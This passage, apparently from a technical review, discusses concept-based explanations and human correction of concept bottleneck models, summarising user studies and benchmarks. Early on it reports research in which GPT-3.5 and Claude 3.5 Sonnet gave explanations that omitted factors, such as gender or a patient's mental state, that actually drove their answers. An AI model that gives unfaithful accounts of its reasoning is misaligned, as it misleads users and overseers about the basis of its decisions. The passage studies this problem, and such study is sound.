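Many language models are available only through an interface that hides their activations. Users can still intervene by rewriting the input to delete a concept or replace its value.

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) change concepts in a model's input to check whether the model explains its answers truthfully. In one example, GPT-3.5 had to choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman in 74 per cent of trials. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and left everything else unchanged, it chose the other candidate, now a woman, 70 per cent of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and character but never gender.

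Matton and colleagues apply the test to whole datasets by having a second language model list the concepts in each question and write the edited versions. They measure a concept's effect as the average difference between the tested model's answers to the original and edited questions. This is similar to the causal concept effect, but for a single question. They then compare these effects with how often the tested model's explanations mention each concept.

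Correlation between concepts is a bigger problem for deletion than for replacement. Suppose an application states the candidate's race, 90 per cent of people with the candidate's name are of that race, and the model's output changes in proportion to the probability it assigns to that race. Deleting the statement lowers the probability only from 100 to 90 per cent, because the model can still infer race from the name, so the test detects a tenth of the true effect. Replacing the stated race with another lowers the probability to zero if the model relies on the statement over the name, so the test detects the whole effect.

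Replacing only the race can also cause problems, because the model may respond unexpectedly if the new race and the old name are an unusual combination. Changing the name as well avoids the mismatch but measures the joint effect of name and race. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't handle some correlated concepts and suggest changing several concepts together in future work.

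Deletion can fail in simpler ways too. In one medical question, the second language model deleted the word "man" but left "he" in a later sentence. In another, it listed the patient's symptoms and the reason for the visit as separate concepts, although both consisted of the same chest pain, sweating and nausea. Deleting only one of them would hardly change the information the model receives.

Deleting a concept and swapping its value can also lead to different conclusions about it. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asked who was incompetent. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o almost always answered that this couldn't be determined. When Matton and colleagues deleted the mention of the men's wealth, both models frequently chose the man who had asked for help. They infer that mentioning social identity had triggered the models' safety training. Swapping the men's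 wealth instead revealed a bias, as GPT-3.5 was more than twice as likely to choose the man asking for help when he was rich.

For the medical questions, Matton and colleagues used only deletion, because it is hard to say what a small change in a clinical value should mean. Some of the measured effects may be too low, because a model can sometimes infer the deleted information from the rest of the question. One question described a 19-year-old who had collapsed at cheerleading practice and had low blood pressure and a slow pulse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's explanations always mentioned these vital signs, but deleting them had an effect of only 0.07, compared with 0.32 for her mental state on arrival, which the explanations never mentioned. The omission of her mental state is good evidence that the explanations were unfaithful, but the small effect of the vital signs is weaker evidence, because the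 model could still infer low blood pressure from the statement that she had collapsed and received fluids on the way to hospital.

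## Do people make better decisions when they can correct concepts?

Unlike an oracle, people make mistakes, get tired and have to work out which concept values are wrong. Shin and colleagues measured 0.7 seconds per concept. At that rate, checking all 112 bird concepts would take about 78 seconds per photograph, or more than two hours for 100 photographs. The person also usually makes the final decision, and may reject a prediction that a correction has improved or accept one that a correction has made worse.

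Few researchers have tested this with people. In Furby, Cunnington and colleagues' *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), people without special expertise did a Blackjack-like task with help from a model. Corrections raised their accuracy only when the model was inaccurate, and the overall gain was not statistically significant. Some results also suggested over-trust. In a second study, people with expertise in dermatology reached 75 per cent accuracy with concepts and corrections, and 81.7 per cent when they also had saliency maps. Every participant in that study could correct concepts, so the effect of the corrections can't be isolated.

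### Emails and sparrows

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran a much larger test with 705 people recruited online. Of these, 363 judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, and 342 decided which of two sparrow species a CUB photograph showed. Each person classified ten items without learning whether their answers were right. The five most accurate people in each group received a £5 bonus.

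For each task, the researchers trained a bottleneck model with six yes-or-no concepts, such as "time pressure" for the emails and "striped chest" for the sparrows. One group of participants had no help, a second saw only the predicted label, and a third also saw which concepts the model had detected. A fourth group could also click on a concept to reverse its value and see whether the label changed. The model was right on eight of each person's ten items.

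| Support | Emails: correct decisions | Sparrows: correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label, concepts and corrections | 83% | 83% |

In the email task, people did better with any of the three kinds of support than without help, and the three kinds did not differ significantly. In the sparrow task, only the two groups that saw concepts did significantly better than people without help. In both tasks, letting people correct concepts had no significant benefit over only showing them the concepts.

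Someone who always copied the model's label would have scored 80 per cent, so the best groups beat the model by only three points. Whether people improve on a model depends on how often it is wrong. With corrections, participants were right on 89 per cent of the sparrows that the model classified correctly and 60 per cent of those it misclassified. If the model is right with probability $m$, their expected accuracy is $0.89m + 0.60(1-m)$, which is higher than $m$ only when $m$ is below about 0.85. The email model was right on 92.3 per cent of its test set, so participants saw its mistakes more than twice as often as they would in ordinary use.

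The next table covers only the group that could correct concepts.

| Behaviour | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| Changed a wrong concept value | 22% | 33% |
| Changed a right concept value | 9% | 5% |
| Never changed any value | 31 of 87 people | 30 of 86 people |
| Accuracy on items with a change | 82% | 88% |
| Accuracy on items without a change | 83% | 79% |

People changed wrong values more often than right ones, but they left at least two thirds of the wrong values unchanged, partly because about a third of participants never changed anything. If everyone saw about the same share of wrong values, the other participants changed roughly half of the wrong ones for the sparrows and a third for the emails.

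Leaving out the people who never changed a concept raised the group's accuracy on the sparrows from 83 to 86 per cent. That was significantly better than the label-only group's 79 per cent, though only just ($p = 0.049$). Most of the improvement came from photographs that the model had misclassified, where accuracy rose from 60 to 65 per cent. On the emails, leaving out such people didn't make the group significantly more accurate than the label-only group.

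The exclusion weakens the comparison because people who use the buttons may be more diligent, and the other groups kept their less diligent members. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that it explains the whole result, since the exclusion brought no comparable improvement on the emails. But it did improve the email results somewhat, raising the correction group's odds of a right answer from 1.65 to 2.04 times those of people who had no help. On the sparrows, the odds rose from 1.98 to 2.69 times those of people who had no help.

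The sparrow study also lost 38 per cent of its recruits, mostly because they failed attention checks. Most of those who failed had no AI support, so the researchers assigned the last 151 recruits to particular groups to even out the numbers. The results didn't change when they used only the first 400 recruits, whom they had assigned at random. Both tasks had only two possible answers, and the researchers removed cues that the model lacked, such as the sender's address. In a real inbox, people could use such cues to catch the model's mistakes without looking at its concepts.

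Corrections had little effect on confidence and trust, though in the sparrow task, people who could correct concepts were more confident than people without help. In both tasks, those who actually made changes were less convinced than the label-only group that the model could outperform a novice. An exploratory analysis suggested that visible concept errors made people more likely to reject a correct label when they couldn't change the concepts. This effect differed significantly between the two groups that saw concepts, but it was too uncertain to establish within either group alone.

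### When should a person's answer replace the model's?

Suppose a model is right about 90 per cent of yes-or-no concept values and a person is right about 85 per cent. Replacing every value with the person's answer lowers concept accuracy from 90 to 85 per cent. If their errors are independent, the person and the model disagree on 22 of every 100 values, and using the person's answers corrects 8.5 mistakes but introduces 13.5 new ones.

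The same person can still improve the concepts if she answers only where she is more accurate than the model. Suppose the 100 values divide as follows.

| Values | Number | Model right | Person right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear to the model | 80 | 76 | 68 |
| Unclear to the model | 20 | 14 | 17 |
| All | 100 | 90 | 85 |

Replacing only the 20 unclear values gives $76 + 17 = 93$ right answers. In general, if a share $q$ of the values goes to the person, and on those values she is right with probability $h$ and the model with probability $m$, concept accuracy changes by

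$$q\,(h-m).$$

The break-even point is $h = m$ on the values that she replaces, whatever their accuracy elsewhere.

The figures of 90 and 85 per cent are realistic for the emails. The email model's reported precision and recall imply that it got about 90 per cent of concept values right on its test set. Two of the researchers labelled the study's emails independently and agreed on 74 per cent of the values, about what we would expect if each were right 85 per cent of the time and their errors were independent. They agreed on 90 per cent of the values for the sparrows, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 95 per cent each.

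Participants chose which values to change, so their break-even point was different. If a share $w$ of the displayed email values was wrong, their changes fixed $0.22w$ of the values and spoiled $0.09(1-w)$. The changes therefore did more good than harm only if $w$ was above 29 per cent. For the sparrows, the break-even point was 13 per cent. On the test sets, about 10 per cent of the email values and 39 per cent of the sparrow values were wrong according to the datasets' labels. The emails in the study were harder than average, but the number of changes participants made suggests that about 19 per cent of their values were wrong, which is still below the break-even point.

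This may be why corrections were associated with better decisions on the sparrows but not on the emails. The estimate is rough because language models produced the dataset's email labels, and some are doubtful. Participants were also encouraged to explore how their changes affected the label, so some changes to values that were already correct were tests rather than mistakes.

### Deferring to someone who may be wrong

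A model could select when to defer to a person, instead of leaving people to search for its errors. *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues, 2025) applies learning to defer, which trains a system to choose between its own answer and a person's. The paper tests this with simulated experts who could be wrong about concepts and about the final prediction.

For a single concept, the idea works as follows. Let $a_j$ be the person's answer for concept $j$, and let $r_j(x)$ be 1 if the system asks her and 0 if it keeps its own estimate. With $\kappa$ for the cost of a question, measured in errors, the system should minimise

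$$E\Big[(1-r_j(x))\,\mathbf 1[\hat c_j \ne c_j] + r_j(x)\big(\mathbf 1[a_j \ne c_j] + \kappa\big)\Big],$$

where $\hat c_j$ is rounded to yes or no and $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true. The best rule is to ask when the person's chance of being right exceeds the model's by more than $\kappa$. In the example with 100 values, she is 15 points more accurate on the unclear ones. The system should ask about them if a question costs 0.10 errors, but not if it costs 0.20.

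To learn this rule, the system needs examples of the person's answers as well as the true values. Someone with different strengths may need a different rule. The model's confidence is a poor substitute, because an encoder can assign high confidence to a wrong value. A rule that treats each concept separately also ignores how much the concept matters to the target, and it can't rule out partial harm.

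### Two helpers with the same accuracy

Studying such effects requires knowing the true concepts and how they determine the target, but this information is rarely available for real datasets. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) reviewed 123 papers published since 2020 and found that 72 used CUB. They judged that five of the ten most common datasets, including the three most popular, had no clear practical use for a corrected concept. They therefore built two artificial benchmarks, one for supporting decisions and one for automating work.

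The decision task is to classify pictures of invented robots as "Glorps" or "Drents". A known rule makes a Glorp more likely if the robot has, for example, pointy feet or a round head, and less likely if it has knees. For a model with corrections, the researchers measure

$$\text{Gain} = P(\text{corrected model is right}) - P(\text{black box is right}),$$

where the black box is an ordinary network trained on the same images. It was right about 88 per cent of the time.

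They compared three sources of corrections: the true values, a simulated expert who was right 80 per cent of the time on every concept, and a small language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which was given a sharper version of the picture. The language model was also right about 80 per cent of the time overall. The table shows the accuracy of a plain bottleneck model that had all seven concepts it needed.

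| Concepts corrected per robot | True values | Simulated expert | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| Up to one | 91.8% | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| Up to three | 91.8% | 86.6% | 83.5% |
| All | 92.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% |

These corrections applied only to robots whose predicted type had a good chance of changing. When the corrections used true values, the model beat the black box by about four points, and nearly all of that gain came from the first correction. When the expert supplied the values, one correction brought the model level with the black box, but further corrections made it worse, probably because the expert began to replace values on which the model was already more than 80 per cent accurate.

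The difference between the two imperfect helpers was due to their answers about the robots' knees. The images were so small that the predictive model could only guess whether a robot had knees, so this concept needed correction most often. The expert was right about knees 80 per cent of the time and the language model only 50 per cent. When the researchers swapped only the helpers' answers about knees, accuracy with up to one correction rose from 83.9 to 88.5 per cent for the language model and fell from 88.6 to 84.0 per cent for the expert.

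Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how useful a helper will be. The simulated expert was also idealised, because real people tend to make more mistakes on hard-to-see features, as the language model did. A newer language model might recognise the knees, but designers would still need to test it on the concepts their own model gets wrong.

The value of corrections also depends on how $f$ uses the concept. Skirzyński and colleagues tested a plausible rule that knees must never count against "Glorp", which reduced the weight on knees to zero. This made the model more accurate before corrections, because it no longer relied on predictions about knees. But correcting every concept then raised accuracy by only one or two points, compared with about eight without the rule.

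### Why side channels did not replace a missing concept

In a second version of the task, the researchers replaced the concept "pointy feet" with six specific foot shapes, the only ones in the training images. In the test images, 40 per cent of the robots had feet in one of four new shapes. All six foot concepts are false for those robots, so even a perfect set of corrections doesn't show whether their feet are pointy.

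With every concept corrected, the plain model was right on 77 per cent of robots with unfamiliar feet and 92 per cent of the rest. Its overall accuracy was 85.7 per cent, about two points below the black box. Three models that receive extra information from the image could in principle have recovered the shape of the feet, but none of them outperformed the black box either. Skirzyński and colleagues traced each failure to a different cause:

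- The concept embedding model encoded the shape of unfamiliar feet, but not in a form that $f$ had learned to use. A probe trained on those robots recovered whether the feet were pointy with 99 per cent accuracy. Probes trained on familiar feet reached only 30 to 90 per cent on the unfamiliar ones.
- A probabilistic model, ProbCBM, replaces a corrected concept's image-based representation with a learned vector for "present" or "absent". For concepts that its detector can't recognise, such as knees, the two vectors were almost identical. A correction therefore erased information from the image and supplied little in return.
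- The energy-based model used one encoding of the image for both concepts and target. Training it to detect the incomplete concepts made that encoding less useful for the target. Without the concept losses, its accuracy before corrections was 8 points higher.

These results are consistent with the earlier bird experiments, in which extra information made up for missing attributes, because the training images in those experiments still showed the attributes, whereas the new foot shapes never appeared in training. The black box wasn't trained on the new shapes either but performed better, perhaps because its training didn't require it to treat the six familiar shapes as separate categories.

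Automatic concept labels created another problem. The researchers trained models on three concept sets chosen or labelled with AI tools, and corrections reduced accuracy in almost every case, even when they were true. For the plain model, true corrections lowered accuracy by an average of 5 to 15 points, depending on the set. To find out why, the researchers "corrected" each model with its own answers, rounded to yes or no. Accuracy fell by a similar amount although no answer had changed, so the models must have relied on leakage in the unrounded values.

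The same problem appeared in real photographs of 25 bird species. Correcting every concept raised accuracy from 39.6 to 70.6 per cent when people had labelled the concepts, but lowered it from 84.8 to 44.5 per cent when the labels were automatic.

### How much work corrections save

In the second benchmark, a model checks whether completed Sudoku grids are valid, a task that needs no human decision in most cases. The model's 27 concepts record whether each row, column and block contains every digit exactly once, and a grid is valid only if all 27 are true. If the model's prediction is too uncertain, a person checks individual concepts instead of the whole grid.

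Coverage is the share of grids that the model ends up classifying. The researchers subtract the average share of concepts that the person had to check:

$$\text{WorkSaved} = \text{coverage} - E\left[\frac{\text{concepts checked}}{27}\right].$$

Each model's confidence threshold was set to reach 99 per cent accuracy on the grids it classified. With clear images and no checks, the plain bottleneck model saved 79.8 per cent of the work, compared with 2.6 per cent for the black box. With up to three checks per uncertain grid, the bottleneck model's coverage rose to 84.0 per cent and the work saved to 81.9 per cent. With unlimited checks, coverage reached 88.5 per cent, but the work saved fell to 74.5 per cent because the extra checks took more work than they saved.

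Many uncertain grids stayed uncertain even when the person had checked everything, because the label predictor had learned a weighted sum instead of the exact rule. On average, it gave grids with two broken constraints a 0.89 probability of being valid. Programming the rule directly would remove the uncertainty for every fully checked grid, but few medical decisions have a rule that simple.

With blurred images, the share of correct concept values fell only from 97.5 to 92.3 per cent. But the share of grids with at least one wrong value rose from 25 to 59 per cent, and the work saved without checks fell from 79.8 to 58.8 per cent.

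The simulated person in this test never makes a mistake. A real person who judged each of the 27 constraints correctly 99 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would check a whole grid without a mistake only 76 per cent of the time. A single mistake on a valid grid makes the exact rule reject it.
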